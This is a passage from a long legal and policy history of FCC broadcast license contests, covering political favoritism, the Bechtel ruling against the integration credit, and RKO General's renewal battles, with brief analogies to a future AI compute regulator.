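Before the Miami hearings, Louis Jaffe, a Harvard professor of administrative law, had accused the FCC of wider abuses. In a September 1957 article in Harper's, reprinted in shortened form in *Television and Radio* (Tyler, 1961), he argued that the FCC's criteria were sensible on paper but in practice had become "spurious criteria, used to justify results otherwise arrived at".

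Jaffe relied mainly on two cases about diversification of media ownership. In Clarksburg, West Virginia, a company with extensive newspaper and broadcasting interests applied for a television station. Its only rival withdrew after accepting $14,390, supposedly to cover its expenses, and the FCC granted the license the next day without considering diversification. In Sacramento, California, the examiner preferred the McClatchy newspaper and radio company, but the commissioners rejected it, almost entirely because it owned other media. The winner had raised its proposed antenna during the hearing to match McClatchy's coverage, and after winning it got permission to lower the antenna.

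The FCC had a partial answer, because it considered diversification "a comparative, not a disqualifying factor", as it said in its 1957 Boston decision, which Silberberg quotes. Sacramento still had rival applicants to compare, but only one applicant remained in Clarksburg. The court nevertheless found that the FCC had not justified ignoring diversification in Clarksburg.

Boston is a better comparison for Sacramento, because in both cities a newspaper company faced rivals with fewer media interests. In Boston, the FCC found that WHDH's local record outweighed diversification, but in Sacramento it gave diversification more weight than almost anything else. The number of competing media does not clearly explain the difference, because the examiner had found many in Sacramento too.

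Party loyalty might explain the contrast, since Boston's Herald-Traveler was a Republican newspaper, McClatchy's papers leaned Democratic, and Republicans held the majority on the FCC. But critics chose these two cases because they contrasted, so the pair cannot show how often party mattered. Commissioners also did not always vote along party lines. Mack, a Democrat, voted with three Republicans in Miami, while Hyde, a Republican, opposed the winners in both Miami and Boston. Jaffe conceded that nobody could prove his charge with the certainty "necessary to hang a man".

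A statistical test of political influence would have to compare applicants with similar records but different party ties and count how often each group won. The 1973 study by Noll, Peck and McGowan suggests that the FCC's stated criteria did not explain the awards very well, but it does not show that party ties explained them.

By June 1958 Schwartz's successor as the subcommittee's chief counsel said he had found improper private contacts in almost every major television case. That suggests applicants thought lobbying worked, or at least feared that their rivals' lobbying would. The contacts don't show whether lobbying changed many results. Stern, after hearing the Miami evidence, thought lobbying had influenced only one commissioner.

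Ray, who wrote *FCC* (1990), ran the agency's complaints division for much of the 1960s and 1970s. In the book's foreword, the reporter Clark Mollenhoff says Ray found that decisions shifted with the political climate under both parties. Mollenhoff also notes that Oren Harris, who took over the House subcommittee after Moulder resigned, acquired an interest in a broadcasting company while he was responsible for overseeing the FCC. Ray was more forgiving, and thought the agency's record was perhaps as good as a realist could expect.

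### The Johnson family's stations

Critics often cite the stations owned by the family of Lyndon Johnson, who was a congressman and then a senator before he became President. His wife, Lady Bird Johnson, bought KTBC, a small radio station in Austin, Texas, in 1943. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1970), Kellam, a family associate, explains that Lady Bird Johnson had money from a trust her mother had set up and that her husband considered broadcasting a good investment.

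KTBC soon moved to a better frequency and, according to Broadcast Pioneers, went from daytime to full-time operation. The business later expanded into television. Time's *The Presidency* describes how the Johnsons bought a struggling station in Waco in 1954. CBS had been negotiating with a new local rival that had a stronger channel but gave its programs to the Johnsons' station instead, and ABC soon did the same. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that the family company held 29 percent of that rival by 1956. Mollenhoff values the whole business at more than $50 million.

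The argument for favoritism rests largely on timing and relationships. According to the biographer Robert Caro, as summarized in Reason's *How to Get Ahead in Radio*, Congress was close to abolishing the FCC in 1943, the year of the KTBC purchase, and Johnson used his influence to save it. Johnson also socialized with one of the commissioners, and Caro thinks the agency knew he was an ally. This gives the FCC a motive to help the Johnsons, but it is not evidence that anyone asked for a favorable ruling or received one in return.

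Frank Stanton, a former president of CBS, said in a Columbia University oral history that there was nothing improper about the Austin television license and that anyone could have applied for it. Stanton had a stake in the matter, since CBS supplied programs to Johnson stations. He also admitted that he could not know what Johnson's associates might have done for him. If nobody else applied, the FCC had no rival to reject in Johnson's favor, and the Austin case is little evidence of how comparative hearings worked. But potential rivals may have stayed away because they expected a powerful politician's family to win.

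### Why the written decision shows so little

Because the FCC's criteria had no fixed weights, a commissioner who secretly favored one applicant could usually justify choosing it by saying that its particular strength mattered most in that case. The written decision could list every applicant's advantages accurately and still conceal the reason for the result.

Courts rarely caught political influence on license awards because they largely left the weighing of applicants to the FCC. In the Springfield case, the D.C. Circuit first upheld the FCC's order as a "reasoned decision", then canceled it after learning about Tenenbaum's visits and letters. Testimony to Congress about private meetings, which the written decisions did not disclose, also led to the reversal of the Miami and Boston awards.

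If a compute regulator compared developers' safety practices without fixing how much each one counts, even honest officials would be suspected of favoritism, and the losing developers would have no reliable way to check whether the suspicion was right. Stricter rules on contact between officials and developers would help only with influence that leaves a record, such as a meeting, a letter or a payment.

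### Pressure over licenses and mergers in 2025 and 2026

The FCC also applies the public interest standard when it renews a broadcast license or approves its sale. Ray notes that the FCC had called slanting the news a "most heinous act", yet by 1990 it had never taken away a license for it, mainly because it feared accusations of censorship. But he adds that the cost and delay of a hearing punished a station whatever the outcome. The FCC can therefore pressure a broadcaster without refusing a license.

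Brendan Carr, whom President Donald Trump made FCC chairman in January 2025, quickly revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had just dismissed. The CBS complaint concerned the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. At the time, CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. In early July, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's private lawsuit over the same interview. The FCC approved the merger two to one on July 24, after Skydance promised not to run diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias.

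Carr said that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the FCC's review and that the promises would help restore trust in the news. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, accusing the FCC of using its power over the merger to extract the settlement and interfere with CBS's journalism. The sequence of events supports her suspicion but does not prove that there was a bargain.

In September 2025 Carr criticized the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He said in a podcast interview that companies could deal with Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC, adding, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Within hours Nexstar, a large owner of ABC affiliates, said it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy the broadcaster Tegna, but said it made the decision on its own. ABC brought Kimmel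 back the following week.

Carr denied threatening anyone's license. He argued that broadcasters, unlike cable channels or podcasts, use the public airwaves for free and owe the public something in return. Earlier commissions, he said, had neglected to enforce this duty. Critics included Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz, who compared the remark to a mobster's threat. Hazlett had warned in 1998 that politicized licensing endangered broadcasters' independence under the First Amendment. The pressure here came publicly from the regulator, so the rules against private lobbying would not have prevented it.

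In January 2026 the FCC's media staff warned that interviews on late-night and daytime talk shows might not qualify for the news exemption from the equal-time rule. The rule requires a station that gives one candidate airtime to offer rivals the same opportunity. The staff said they were enforcing a law that Congress had written to stop stations from favoring candidates. Gomez replied that the law had not changed and that the warning would discourage stations from interviewing politicians.

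## The ownership and management credit struck down in Bechtel v. FCC

In July 1965 the FCC published its first official statement of how it would compare applicants for a broadcast license. It said it would prefer applicants whose owners would manage the station themselves, a preference lawyers called the integration credit. By the late 1980s this credit often decided who won. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in 1993, after the FCC had used it for 28 years without collecting any evidence that the credit led to better broadcasting.

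### The 1965 Policy Statement

The FCC wanted its decisions to be clearer and more consistent. It also wanted to stop hearings from dwelling on evidence that had little to do with the public interest. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, reprints the statement, in which the FCC named two aims: "the best practicable service to the public" and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media. The FCC then explained how it would treat seven factors:

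- Diversification was of primary importance. An applicant's other media interests counted more heavily if they were large or close to the community.
- Full-time participation by owners in running the station, or integration, was of substantial importance.
- Program plans mattered only if the differences between applicants were "material and substantial".
- A past broadcast record mattered only if it was unusually good or unusually bad.
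- Efficient use of the frequency covered engineering advantages, such as a signal that reached more people.
- Character mattered only if the FCC had made it an issue in the case.
- Applicants could ask the FCC to consider other factors.

The FCC refused to give these factors fixed values because it considered the differences between applicants "almost infinitely variable", but it cut much from the hearings. Judges would no longer ordinarily take evidence on program plans, which tended to be similar, or on staffing and studios. Broadcasting experience became a minor consideration, since a newcomer could acquire it. When two applicants owned no other media, these cuts often left integration as the main difference between them.

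Two commissioners dissented, according to Petro's 1996 law journal comment, *A New Trial for Solomon*. Robert E. Lee pointed out that the winner of a hearing could sell the station to someone who would have lost the hearing. Rosel Hyde expected that applicants would be forced to become so alike that the FCC would decide cases on "trivial differences". He also objected to favoring a novice who promised to manage a station over a more prudent applicant who would hire professionals. Susan Bechtel, an applicant for a small radio station in Delaware, made much the same objection about 25 years later.

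### From a tiebreaker to a formula

The preference began in a much milder form, as Judge Stephen Williams (1993) explained in *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission, Respondent*, the decision that struck it down. In 1947 the FCC said it was inclined to prefer an owner who would run the station personally if other significant factors were equal. It treated this integration of ownership and management as a clue to whether an applicant would keep its promises and respond to the community, and it used better clues when it had them. In a 1950 case with three applicants, Petro notes, the FCC passed over an individual who planned to manage the station himself and chose the company with the least integration.

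In 1965 the FCC declared integration "important per se". It later refused to consider whether some other arrangement, such as hiring a manager who lived in the town, would serve the same purpose. By the late 1980s it was calculating the credit with a formula modeled on an index of market concentration from antitrust law:

Score for each owner-manager = 10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

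An applicant's total was the sum of these scores. Suppose two partners each own half of a station, and one promises to work 40 hours a week and the other 20. The full-time partner earns 5,000 points and the half-time partner 1,250, for a total of 6,250. Anyone who promised fewer than 20 hours earned nothing.

The FCC could improve an applicant's standing for "qualitative" reasons, including an owner-manager's local residence, civic work, broadcasting experience or minority status. But these factors could not overcome a "clear" numerical advantage, which the FCC defined as at least 1,250 points. The table shows how this rule affected a sole owner competing with another who promised 40 hours.

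| Hours promised per week | Score | Points behind a 40-hour rival | Can qualitative factors close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,000 | 0 | Yes |
| 37.5 | 8,789 | 1,211 | Yes |
| 37 | 8,556 | 1,444 | No |
| 36 | 8,100 | 1,900 | No |
| 30 | 5,625 | 4,375 | No |

Williams gave the example of a newcomer who knows nothing about broadcasting or the community but promises to work 40 hours a week. The newcomer's rival is a veteran broadcaster who has lived in the community all his life and promises 36 hours. The newcomer scores 10,000 and the veteran 8,100, so the newcomer wins the preference. If the veteran had promised another hour and a half, the FCC would have gone on to consider his experience and local ties.

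Real cases had similar results. In one, an applicant lost even though its proposed owner-manager had 31 years of broadcasting experience and nobody on the winning side had any. An applicant could also lose because it owned other media or because a rival would cover an area with poor service. But the FCC's Review Board observed in 1988 that the difference in integration scores was "quite frequently" all that separated the winner from the losers.

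### Owners on paper

Two changes in the FCC's rules made the credit much easier to exploit. In 1981 the FCC began leaving passive investors out of the calculation if they agreed to have no influence over the station. In 1982 it cut the time that owners normally had to keep a station from three years to one.

Ignoring passive investors helped applicants with little money of their own raise capital, and easier sales let failing stations pass to people who could run them better. Together, the two changes let investors put up nearly all the money, find someone who would promise to manage the station full time, and give that person formal control. The applicant would receive full integration credit, win the license and sell the station a year later, even though the FCC had said in 1965 that applicants should keep their integration promises "on a permanent basis". The buyer did not have to manage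 the station, and the Communications Act barred the FCC from comparing the buyer with other possible owners.

The resulting ownership structures could be lopsided. In a 1986 case, one applicant received full credit for a general partner who had paid $10 for 10 percent of the equity. Another applicant won with the help of a proposed director of public affairs who held 14.3 percent of the voting stock but only 0.84 percent of the total equity. The FCC had also once treated the officers of an insurance company's broadcasting subsidiary as its "owners", although the insurer belonged to 2.5 million policyholders.

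The FCC rejected some of the more obvious shams. It denied credit to one applicant whose proposed full-time manager was a 21-year-old housekeeper with no business experience and little idea of what running a radio station involved. In another case, an FCC judge found that a father had used his daughter as a "front" to gain credit for female ownership and avoid a demerit for his other media interests. Such findings required evidence of what people privately intended. Rivals usually had to produce that evidence, and without it the FCC took most applicants at their word.

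It also did little to hold winners to their promises. They had to report departures from their plans only once, on the first anniversary of the station's test broadcasts. Winners who had been sincere when they applied apparently faced no penalty for changing their minds.

Blake writes that applicants broke their promises about programs and ownership or kept them only briefly. Nobody knows how often this happened, because the FCC never measured how long its winners stayed.

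### The contest for Selbyville

The case that ended the credit concerned a low-power FM station that would serve about 35,000 people around Selbyville, Delaware, and Ocean City, Maryland. Nine applicants filed for it and four remained, none of whose owners had run a radio station, according to Judge Silberman's opinion in *Susan M. Bechtel, Appellant, v. Federal Communications Commission, Appellee* (1992).

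| Applicant | Proposed manager | Integration claimed | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Broadcasting | Herman Stamps, a retired dentist and one of four equal partners | 100% | 33,350 |
| Galaxy Communications | Alexander Soroka, a retired Westinghouse employee and sole owner | 100% | 39,753 |
| Selbyville Broadcasting | Rita Capobianchi, sole owner, who worked at her husband's engineering firm | 100% | 33,644 |
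| Susan Bechtel | An experienced manager whom she would hire | None | 40,465 |

Stamps owned only a quarter of Anchor, so the company would have earned 2,500 points if the FCC had counted his partners' shares. He received full credit because the partners, his close friends for 25 years, promised not to discuss the station with him. When a lawyer asked how he expected to get along with them, he said he knew what the law expected of him and added, "I mean there's a real world, and then there's this." Stamps, who had three homes and a yacht, also promised to move to Selbyville and work there full time.

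The credit also gave applicants a reason to keep experts away from the station. Capobianchi would have left her family in suburban Maryland during the week, and her husband, a communications engineer, would not have advised her. Soroka had to deny that his son, a radio engineer, would have much influence. Bechtel had vacationed in the area for about 40 years and planned to consult friends in broadcasting and her husband, a communications lawyer. She could be open about this because she was not claiming the credit.

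The FCC's decision makers all judged Stamps's intentions from the same testimony, but they disagreed about whether to believe him. In 1989 the administrative law judge believed him, found Anchor and Galaxy tied on integration, and broke the tie for Anchor largely because its owners were Black. The Review Board doubted Stamps's promises and chose Galaxy in 1990. In 1991 the commissioners sided with the judge and gave the license back to Anchor.

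Bechtel's station would have reached 21 percent more people than Anchor's, but the judge gave her only a "very slight" preference for this because the area already had at least five stations. He would not admit her plan to hire a manager as evidence, according to Petro, who interviewed one of the lawyers in the case. The judge and the Review Board had no power to change the integration policy, and the commissioners, who could have changed it, dismissed her objections in a footnote and said that a general rulemaking would be a better place to raise them.

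### The 1992 ruling

In the first appeal, usually called *Bechtel I*, the D.C. Circuit rejected Galaxy's claim that Stamps's plan was a sham. The court deferred to the judge, who had heard Stamps testify and believed him, and to the commissioners, who had agreed with the judge. Bechtel argued more broadly that even if every promise was sincere, the two rule changes of the early 1980s had removed any rationale the credit once had.

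Silberman thought the changes appeared to "eviscerate" the original rationale. He was also struck by the lack of examples. Bechtel had challenged the FCC and her rivals to name anyone who had won on an integration plan in the previous ten years and then kept to it for much more than a year. None named one. She offered an example of her own, a winner who had contracted within five months to sell a station for more than $4 million.

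In 1992 the court left the credit in place but required the FCC to defend it. The FCC had adopted the credit in a policy statement, without the public notice and comment that a binding rule requires. An agency may do this, but it must then be ready to justify the policy whenever someone challenges it in a case. Silberman added that because courts let an agency base policy on its expert predictions, the agency has a duty "to evaluate its policies over time to ascertain whether they work".

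The FCC opened a rulemaking on whether to keep, change or drop the credit. In Bechtel's case, however, it required her to show that the rule changes had clearly removed the basis for the policy, and it concluded that she had not.

In *Flagstaff Broadcasting Foundation v. FCC*, a 1992 case about a new FM station in Arizona, another applicant complained that the FCC had refused to consider its proposal or answer its challenge to the credit. The court sent that case back to the FCC too and criticized how the agency had handled Bechtel's. In 1993 the FCC finally defended the credit more fully. It argued that owner-managers had better incentives, more interest in the station and better information than absentee owners, and that integration could be measured objectively. It also thought that changing the standard before the rulemaking ended would be unfair, because applicants had spent heavily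 in reliance on the old one.

### The FCC's four arguments

Bechtel appealed again, and Williams took up the FCC's arguments in turn in the decision usually called *Bechtel II*.

The FCC said that owners would serve the community and obey the rules more carefully than employees because they had money and legal responsibility at stake. But its scoring counted voting power instead of money at stake and ignored insulated investors, so the partner who had paid $10 scored as a full owner. Directors of nonprofit companies could earn full credit with no financial stake. Having owners manage their stations also added little legal deterrence, since employees could already go to prison for willfully breaking the broadcasting laws and absentee owners could already lose their licenses.

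The FCC argued that an owner who worked at the station would take more interest in how it ran. Even if this was true, the FCC had not explained why a modest advantage in interest should outweigh a large difference in skill or experience. Executives often supervise several businesses for a few hours each without neglecting any of them. An owner who came in every morning could still work fewer than 20 hours a week and receive no credit. The credit had also made an applicant's promise to manage the station less informative. Before the FCC rewarded that promise, someone who made it probably wanted to manage the station. Once the promise could help win a license worth millions of dollars, almost every applicant had a reason to make it.

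The FCC also thought owners would learn more by being on the premises, because they would see the mail and meet visitors. Galaxy, which had joined Bechtel's attack, called it "sheer myth" that people flocked to their local studio to present their views. Reading the mail might take a few hours a week, which hardly justified a 20-hour minimum. Living in the town for years seemed a better way to learn what the town needed, but the FCC treated local residence as a qualitative factor, which a 1,250-point gap could cancel.

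The FCC's best argument in principle was that the credit was objective. The alternative was to judge whose programs would be better, which was subjective and awkward for a government bound by the First Amendment. But the precise scores rested on arbitrary judgments. The FCC had no data to show that it should square the hours rather than cube them, and its treatment of ownership was no better supported. A full-time manager who owned 55 percent of a company had no clear advantage over a rival's manager who owned 45 percent, although only the first was sure of control. Yet an 88 percent share gave a decisive 1,300-point lead over a 75 percent share, although either was enough for control.

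The FCC also had to decide which jobs counted as management. In 1982 its Review Board gave credit for directors of minority, women's and community affairs. In 1988 it denied credit for a director of public and community affairs because that person would not set policy. It did not mention the earlier case.

Williams also doubted the credit because most American companies do not require their owners to be managers. The FCC replied that McDonald's required its franchise holders to help run their restaurants. He cited a study of fast-food contracts from 1971, in which only 12 percent required the franchise holder to manage full time, and noted that the average McDonald's franchise holder had two or three restaurants. This part of the opinion is less convincing because a radio station earns its money from advertisers, so the most profitable way to run one is not necessarily the best way to serve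 a small town.

The FCC's own conduct was stronger evidence against the credit. When it relaxed the rules on station sales in 1982, it reasoned that a buyer could rescue a struggling station with new capital and ideas. In 1989 it said that a buyer willing to pay the market price would be more likely to give audiences what they wanted than an owner who wanted to leave. The FCC therefore favored owner-managers when it awarded a license, but not when the station was later sold. Bechtel argued that her stronger signal would keep reaching more people after the first owner left. The FCC could not really answer this because it did not know how long first owners stayed.

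### The duty to test a criterion

After 28 years, the FCC had no evidence that integration achieved any of the benefits the agency claimed for it. Its final argument was that courts should defer to its predictions. Williams replied that the FCC had had almost three decades to find out whether these predictions were right, and that relying on them untested had begun "to look a bit threadbare". The court held that continuing to use the credit was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for an agency decision without a reasonable basis. It ordered the FCC to consider Bechtel's application without the credit.

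Nobody had tested whether owner-managers ran better stations, so the ruling left that question open. The FCC could have recorded how long winners kept to their plans, or compared rule violations at stations with and without owner-managers. It could also have argued that the public interest in broadcasting can't be measured. Williams allowed that this could be true, especially given the First Amendment, but the FCC had presented its claims as facts about how stations behaved. The court's demand was fairly modest, because it let the agency start with a plausible guess and objected only because the agency never tested it.

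Regular testing would have caught some of the problems, but Williams doubted that any recipe for choosing good owners would work for long. If an agency studied successful broadcasters and rewarded what they had in common, applicants would copy or fake those features, which would then predict less. He also thought that leaving the choice to the commissioners' intuition would invite corruption. A compute regulator could face similar faking if it rewarded developers for the share of their staff who worked on safety. Even if that share had once been a good sign of a careful developer, a company could raise it by giving some engineers new job titles.

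The FCC gave credits for minority and female ownership as additions to an owner's integration credit. KPMG traces them to a contest for a television license in Orlando, Florida, where a quarter of the population was Black. One applicant had two Black shareholders with about 7 percent each, and the FCC refused to count this in its favor because the Communications Act was "color blind". The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 1973, holding that minority ownership deserved credit when it was likely to broaden the range of views on the air. The FCC extended the idea to women in 1975, later giving them a smaller credit, and made minority ownership a formal policy in 1978. In *Metro Broadcasting* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the minority credit, relying on what it considered extensive evidence that more minority owners would mean more diverse programs. But in *Lamprecht v. FCC* (1992),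 the D.C. Circuit found no such evidence about women and held the female credit unconstitutional. The minority credit lasted until *Bechtel II* struck down the integration credit on which it depended. Blake writes that many winning applicants included minority owner-managers, but ownership often changed soon afterwards, so the policy did little for lasting minority participation.

Most of those who advised the FCC on what to do next wanted to build on the factors that had once enhanced the integration credit, such as local residence and civic work. Petro proposed a point system that would give an applicant 20 points for more than ten years of local residence with substantial civic participation, up to 15 for recent broadcasting experience, and 10 for having found the available channel. Residence would count only if it began before anyone asked the FCC to add the channel, so nobody could gain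 points by moving to town for the contest. Passive investors would count as owners, and the winner would have to keep the station for at least three years. Past residence is much harder to fake than a promise to move, but the FCC would still have needed to find out whether long-time residents ran better stations.

The FCC froze the hearings because of *Bechtel II*, and it had not settled on new criteria when Congress replaced the hearings for commercial stations with auctions in 1997. Some of the old contests continued into 1999. The rivals in the *Lamprecht* case were still seeking the FCC's approval for a settlement, and the agency issued another order in the Selbyville case, *In re Applications of Anchor Broadcasting Limited Partnership*, ten years after its judge had first awarded the station to Anchor.

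## RKO General and challenges to existing license holders

For most of the period, a broadcast license lasted three years, and anyone could apply for the channel when it expired. By then the license holder had built a station and found an audience, while a challenger had only plans. The three-year limit would mean little if the FCC always renewed licenses, but if it treated both applicants as newcomers, a broadcaster could serve its city well and still lose its investment to a rival with better promises. The longest fight over this problem involved RKO General, a chain of stations owned by the General Tire and Rubber Company. A rival first challenged RKO in 1965, and the company was still trying to save its licenses in 1988.

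Before WHDH lost its Boston channel in 1969, license holders almost always won. In a 1951 case, the FCC renewed the license of Hearst's Baltimore radio station, although the challenger was stronger in several respects. *Right to a Comparative Hearing*, a 1972 article in the Duke Law Journal, explains that the FCC thought it safer to keep an established service than to rely on promised programs that might never appear. In a 1963 case, the FCC treated past performance as the most reliable guide to what a station would do next.

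The FCC had good reason to distrust applicants' promises. *Comparing the Incomparable*, a 1976 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, cites a sample of 35 hearings between 1952 and 1965. The winners promised to give an average of 31.5 percent of their airtime to local live programs but delivered 11.8 percent.

### The fight for Channel 9 in Los Angeles

RKO had run KHJ-TV, on Channel 9 in Los Angeles, since 1951. It applied to renew its license in August 1965, and two months later Fidelity Television, a group of local investors, applied to use the channel from the suburb of Norwalk.

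Davis (1975) writes in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that the hearing examiner said neither applicant was "any bargain". RKO's station, KHJ, mostly showed old films and had ignored complaints about the violence in some of them. Fidelity planned to have inexperienced shareholders supervise the station part time, and the examiner suspected that it had invented this plan to win the license. He recommended Fidelity anyway in August 1969, to give it a chance to do better than RKO.

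The case also grew more complicated in March 1967, when the Justice Department sued General Tire and its subsidiaries over "reciprocity", or buying from suppliers who bought from them in return. For example, a company that wanted to sell materials to General Tire might advertise on RKO's stations. Fidelity wanted the FCC to examine these deals, and the parties argued for years over how much of the evidence belonged in a hearing about one television station.

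### The 1970 policy

While the Los Angeles case awaited a decision from the commissioners, broadcasters asked Congress to protect them from another decision like the one against WHDH. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill that would have made the FCC decide first whether the license holder had served the public interest. If so, the FCC would have renewed the license without considering other applicants. The New York Times compared the bill to an election law under which nobody could run for office until the incumbent had been impeached, but more than 100 representatives and over 20 senators supported the idea.

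Citizens' groups fought the bill, and in January 1970 the FCC adopted a compromise without first asking for public comment. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970), a license holder would win if it had provided "substantial" service without serious deficiencies. The FCC defined substantial service as solid and ample, more than the minimum needed for renewal when nobody else applied. Improvements made after a challenger filed did not count, and one good year at the end of the term was not enough. The FCC would compare the applicants only if the license holder failed this test.

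The FCC argued that few people would invest in a station if they could lose it despite good service. Those who did might provide as little service as possible and take quick profits. A compute regulator would face a similar problem if it asked a developer to build a data center in return for a share of compute that might go to a rival three years later.

Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, comparing the policy to a rule that nobody could sell a new magazine, car or breakfast cereal without first proving the existing ones inadequate. But he conceded that an outstanding broadcaster should not have to endure a long hearing because "some fly-by-night" wanted its license. He also thought the policy might push weaker stations to improve, since they could now earn protection from challengers.

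The D.C. Circuit struck the policy down in June 1971. Wright (1971), in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that the policy violated the *Ashbacker* rule because a challenger could lose without any hearing on its own application. He agreed that the FCC should judge license holders mainly on their records, and that superior service should be "a plus of major significance", but the challenger still needed a chance to show that it would be better.

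Wright also worried about the policy's effect on competition. Preparing and presenting a challenge in a large city could cost $250,000, and few people would spend that much with so little hope of winning. Nobody had filed a competing application against a television renewal in over a year. One of the groups that brought the case, Black Efforts for Soul in Television, wanted to open station ownership to minorities. According to undisputed testimony, racial minorities owned no more than a dozen of the country's 7,500 broadcast licenses. Nearly all the good channels already had owners, so a policy of keeping those owners would preserve this imbalance.

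Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but saw the need for more stability. He wrote that Congress would have to change the law to allow a two-step process.

### Two weak applicants

The FCC therefore had to compare RKO and Fidelity in full. It heard their arguments in October 1971 but had not decided by March 1973, when Fidelity asked the D.C. Circuit to order a decision. The court found that the FCC had delayed unreasonably. In December 1973 the commissioners rejected the examiner's recommendation and renewed RKO's license by three votes to two.

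| Factor | Examiner, 1969 | FCC's main opinion, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| RKO's past service | Poor | Average |
| Diversification | Fidelity better | No preference |
| Local ownership | Fidelity better | Equal |
| Management by owners | Demerit for Fidelity | Equal |
| General Tire's reciprocity | No demerit for RKO | No demerit for RKO |
| Winner | Fidelity | RKO |

Having found the applicants equal, the FCC broke the tie by giving RKO credit for the value of continuing an existing service.

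In 1975 the D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision. Davis called the applicants "essentially equally poor contenders" and held that the FCC could choose the one already on the air. The diversification finding was harder to defend, but he accepted the FCC's view that RKO let its stations run independently and that Los Angeles had plenty of other media.

Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case. In a statement published with the D.C. Circuit's *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, he listed RKO's other holdings, including television stations in New York, Boston and Memphis, radio stations in several large cities and cable franchises serving almost 100 communities. Fidelity owned no other media, although a few of its shareholders had small interests. Bazelon could not find any earlier case in which the FCC had treated such a large difference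 in media ownership as no difference.

Bazelon objected even more strongly to the tiebreaker, which gave RKO credit for continuing an existing service. He argued that RKO had not earned the credit, because the FCC had rated its service as merely average. Every license holder could claim the credit, however badly it had performed, so stations had no reason to improve. Davis had defended the result partly by arguing that minimal service was better than none, but Bazelon pointed out that Los Angeles would have had a Channel 9 whichever applicant won.

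Bazelon was right about the tiebreaker, but that did not make Fidelity a good choice. The judges who denied a rehearing called Fidelity a "nothing" applicant. They added that the FCC might have rejected both companies, but that nobody had raised this. A comparative hearing could identify the better of two applicants without showing that either deserved the license.

### Renewal expectancy

A renewal expectancy is the advantage that the FCC gives an existing license holder with a satisfactory record. The FCC and the D.C. Circuit settled how it would work in two decisions about a television station in Daytona Beach, Florida.

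In 1976 the FCC renewed Cowles's license for the station, although the challenger, Central Florida Enterprises, had advantages on diversification and management by owners, and Cowles had moved its main studio without permission. The D.C. Circuit set the renewal aside in 1978 because the FCC had relied on an overall impression of the two applicants, and the court could not tell how the agency had weighed Cowles's record against the challenger's advantages.

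The FCC renewed the license again in 1981, but this time it explained its method. The renewal expectancy would be one factor in a full comparison, and it would count for more if the license holder had a better past record. The FCC gave three reasons for the expectancy: a challenger might not keep its promises, broadcasters needed some security to invest in good service, and replacing them case by case would reorganize the industry haphazardly. The D.C. Circuit accepted this approach in 1982, though it was still troubled that no television license holder had ever lost an ordinary comparative challenge, a category that excluded WHDH because of its unusual history.

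The results changed little. Tollin and Kirk, two communications lawyers, found in *The Comparative Renewal Process* (1993) that challengers "virtually never" won a comparison once the license holder had earned a renewal expectancy. They wanted the FCC to adopt a two-step process for cellular telephone licenses, but the D.C. Circuit had also complained, in 1984, that it was still waiting to see the FCC properly deny a renewal expectancy.

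Challengers hardly ever won, but they could still make a renewal very expensive. *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing* (Gold, 1980) cites a commissioner's figure of $3.5 million for the first stage of a hearing alone. One owner of stations in Miami and Jacksonville told the FCC that its own staff had to review 14,000 pages to answer one of 299 written questions.

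### How RKO lost Boston

The license for RKO's Boston television station, WNAC, came up for renewal in 1969, and two rivals applied for the channel. An administrative law judge recommended renewal in 1974. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then began investigating General Tire, and in December 1975 one of the rivals asked the FCC to reopen the case, accusing General Tire of bribing officials and keeping secret accounts.

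RKO told the FCC in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". General Tire had been dealing with the SEC's inquiry since May 1975. In February 1976 it told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings, but RKO did not tell the FCC about them until May. In July 1977 General Tire released a report it had prepared under a settlement with the SEC. In it, the company admitted to wide-ranging misconduct, including bribery abroad and secret cash funds for political contributions at home.

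In June 1980 the FCC found RKO unfit to keep its television licenses in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. Gold cites an estimate that the decision could cost the company $300 million. *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1980), which concerns RKO's thirteen other stations, calls the decision a "gross injustice" and notes that the commissioners overruled both their own judge and their broadcast staff.

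RKO appealed, and the D.C. Circuit rejected most of the FCC's case. *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Mikva, 1981) held that the FCC could not disqualify RKO for reciprocity deals from the early 1960s. The law on such deals had been unclear then, and in 1973 the FCC had decided that essentially the same conduct did not deserve even a demerit. The FCC had also accused RKO of knowingly filing false financial reports, but it had not given RKO a hearing on whether the errors were deliberate. General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting counted against RKO, but the FCC had not considered it enough to take the licenses away.

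The remaining ground was RKO's lack of candor. Mikva held that a license applicant had to volunteer facts that mattered to the FCC's decision, even if a defendant in court could have stayed silent. The FCC had more than 10,000 stations to license and depended on applicants to tell it the truth. RKO argued that it had not misled anyone, but the court quoted an earlier Supreme Court statement that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." The court upheld the loss of the Boston license but sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC, because the lack of candor had occurred in the Boston proceeding.

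The FCC had not given RKO a formal hearing on candor either, though it admitted that one would probably have been appropriate in a normal case. Mikva thought a hearing would have served no purpose because RKO's own documents proved its lack of candor. He was probably right about the documents, but it is somewhat uncomfortable that the only charge to survive was one RKO never had a regular chance to contest at a hearing.

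### From ranking character to requiring it

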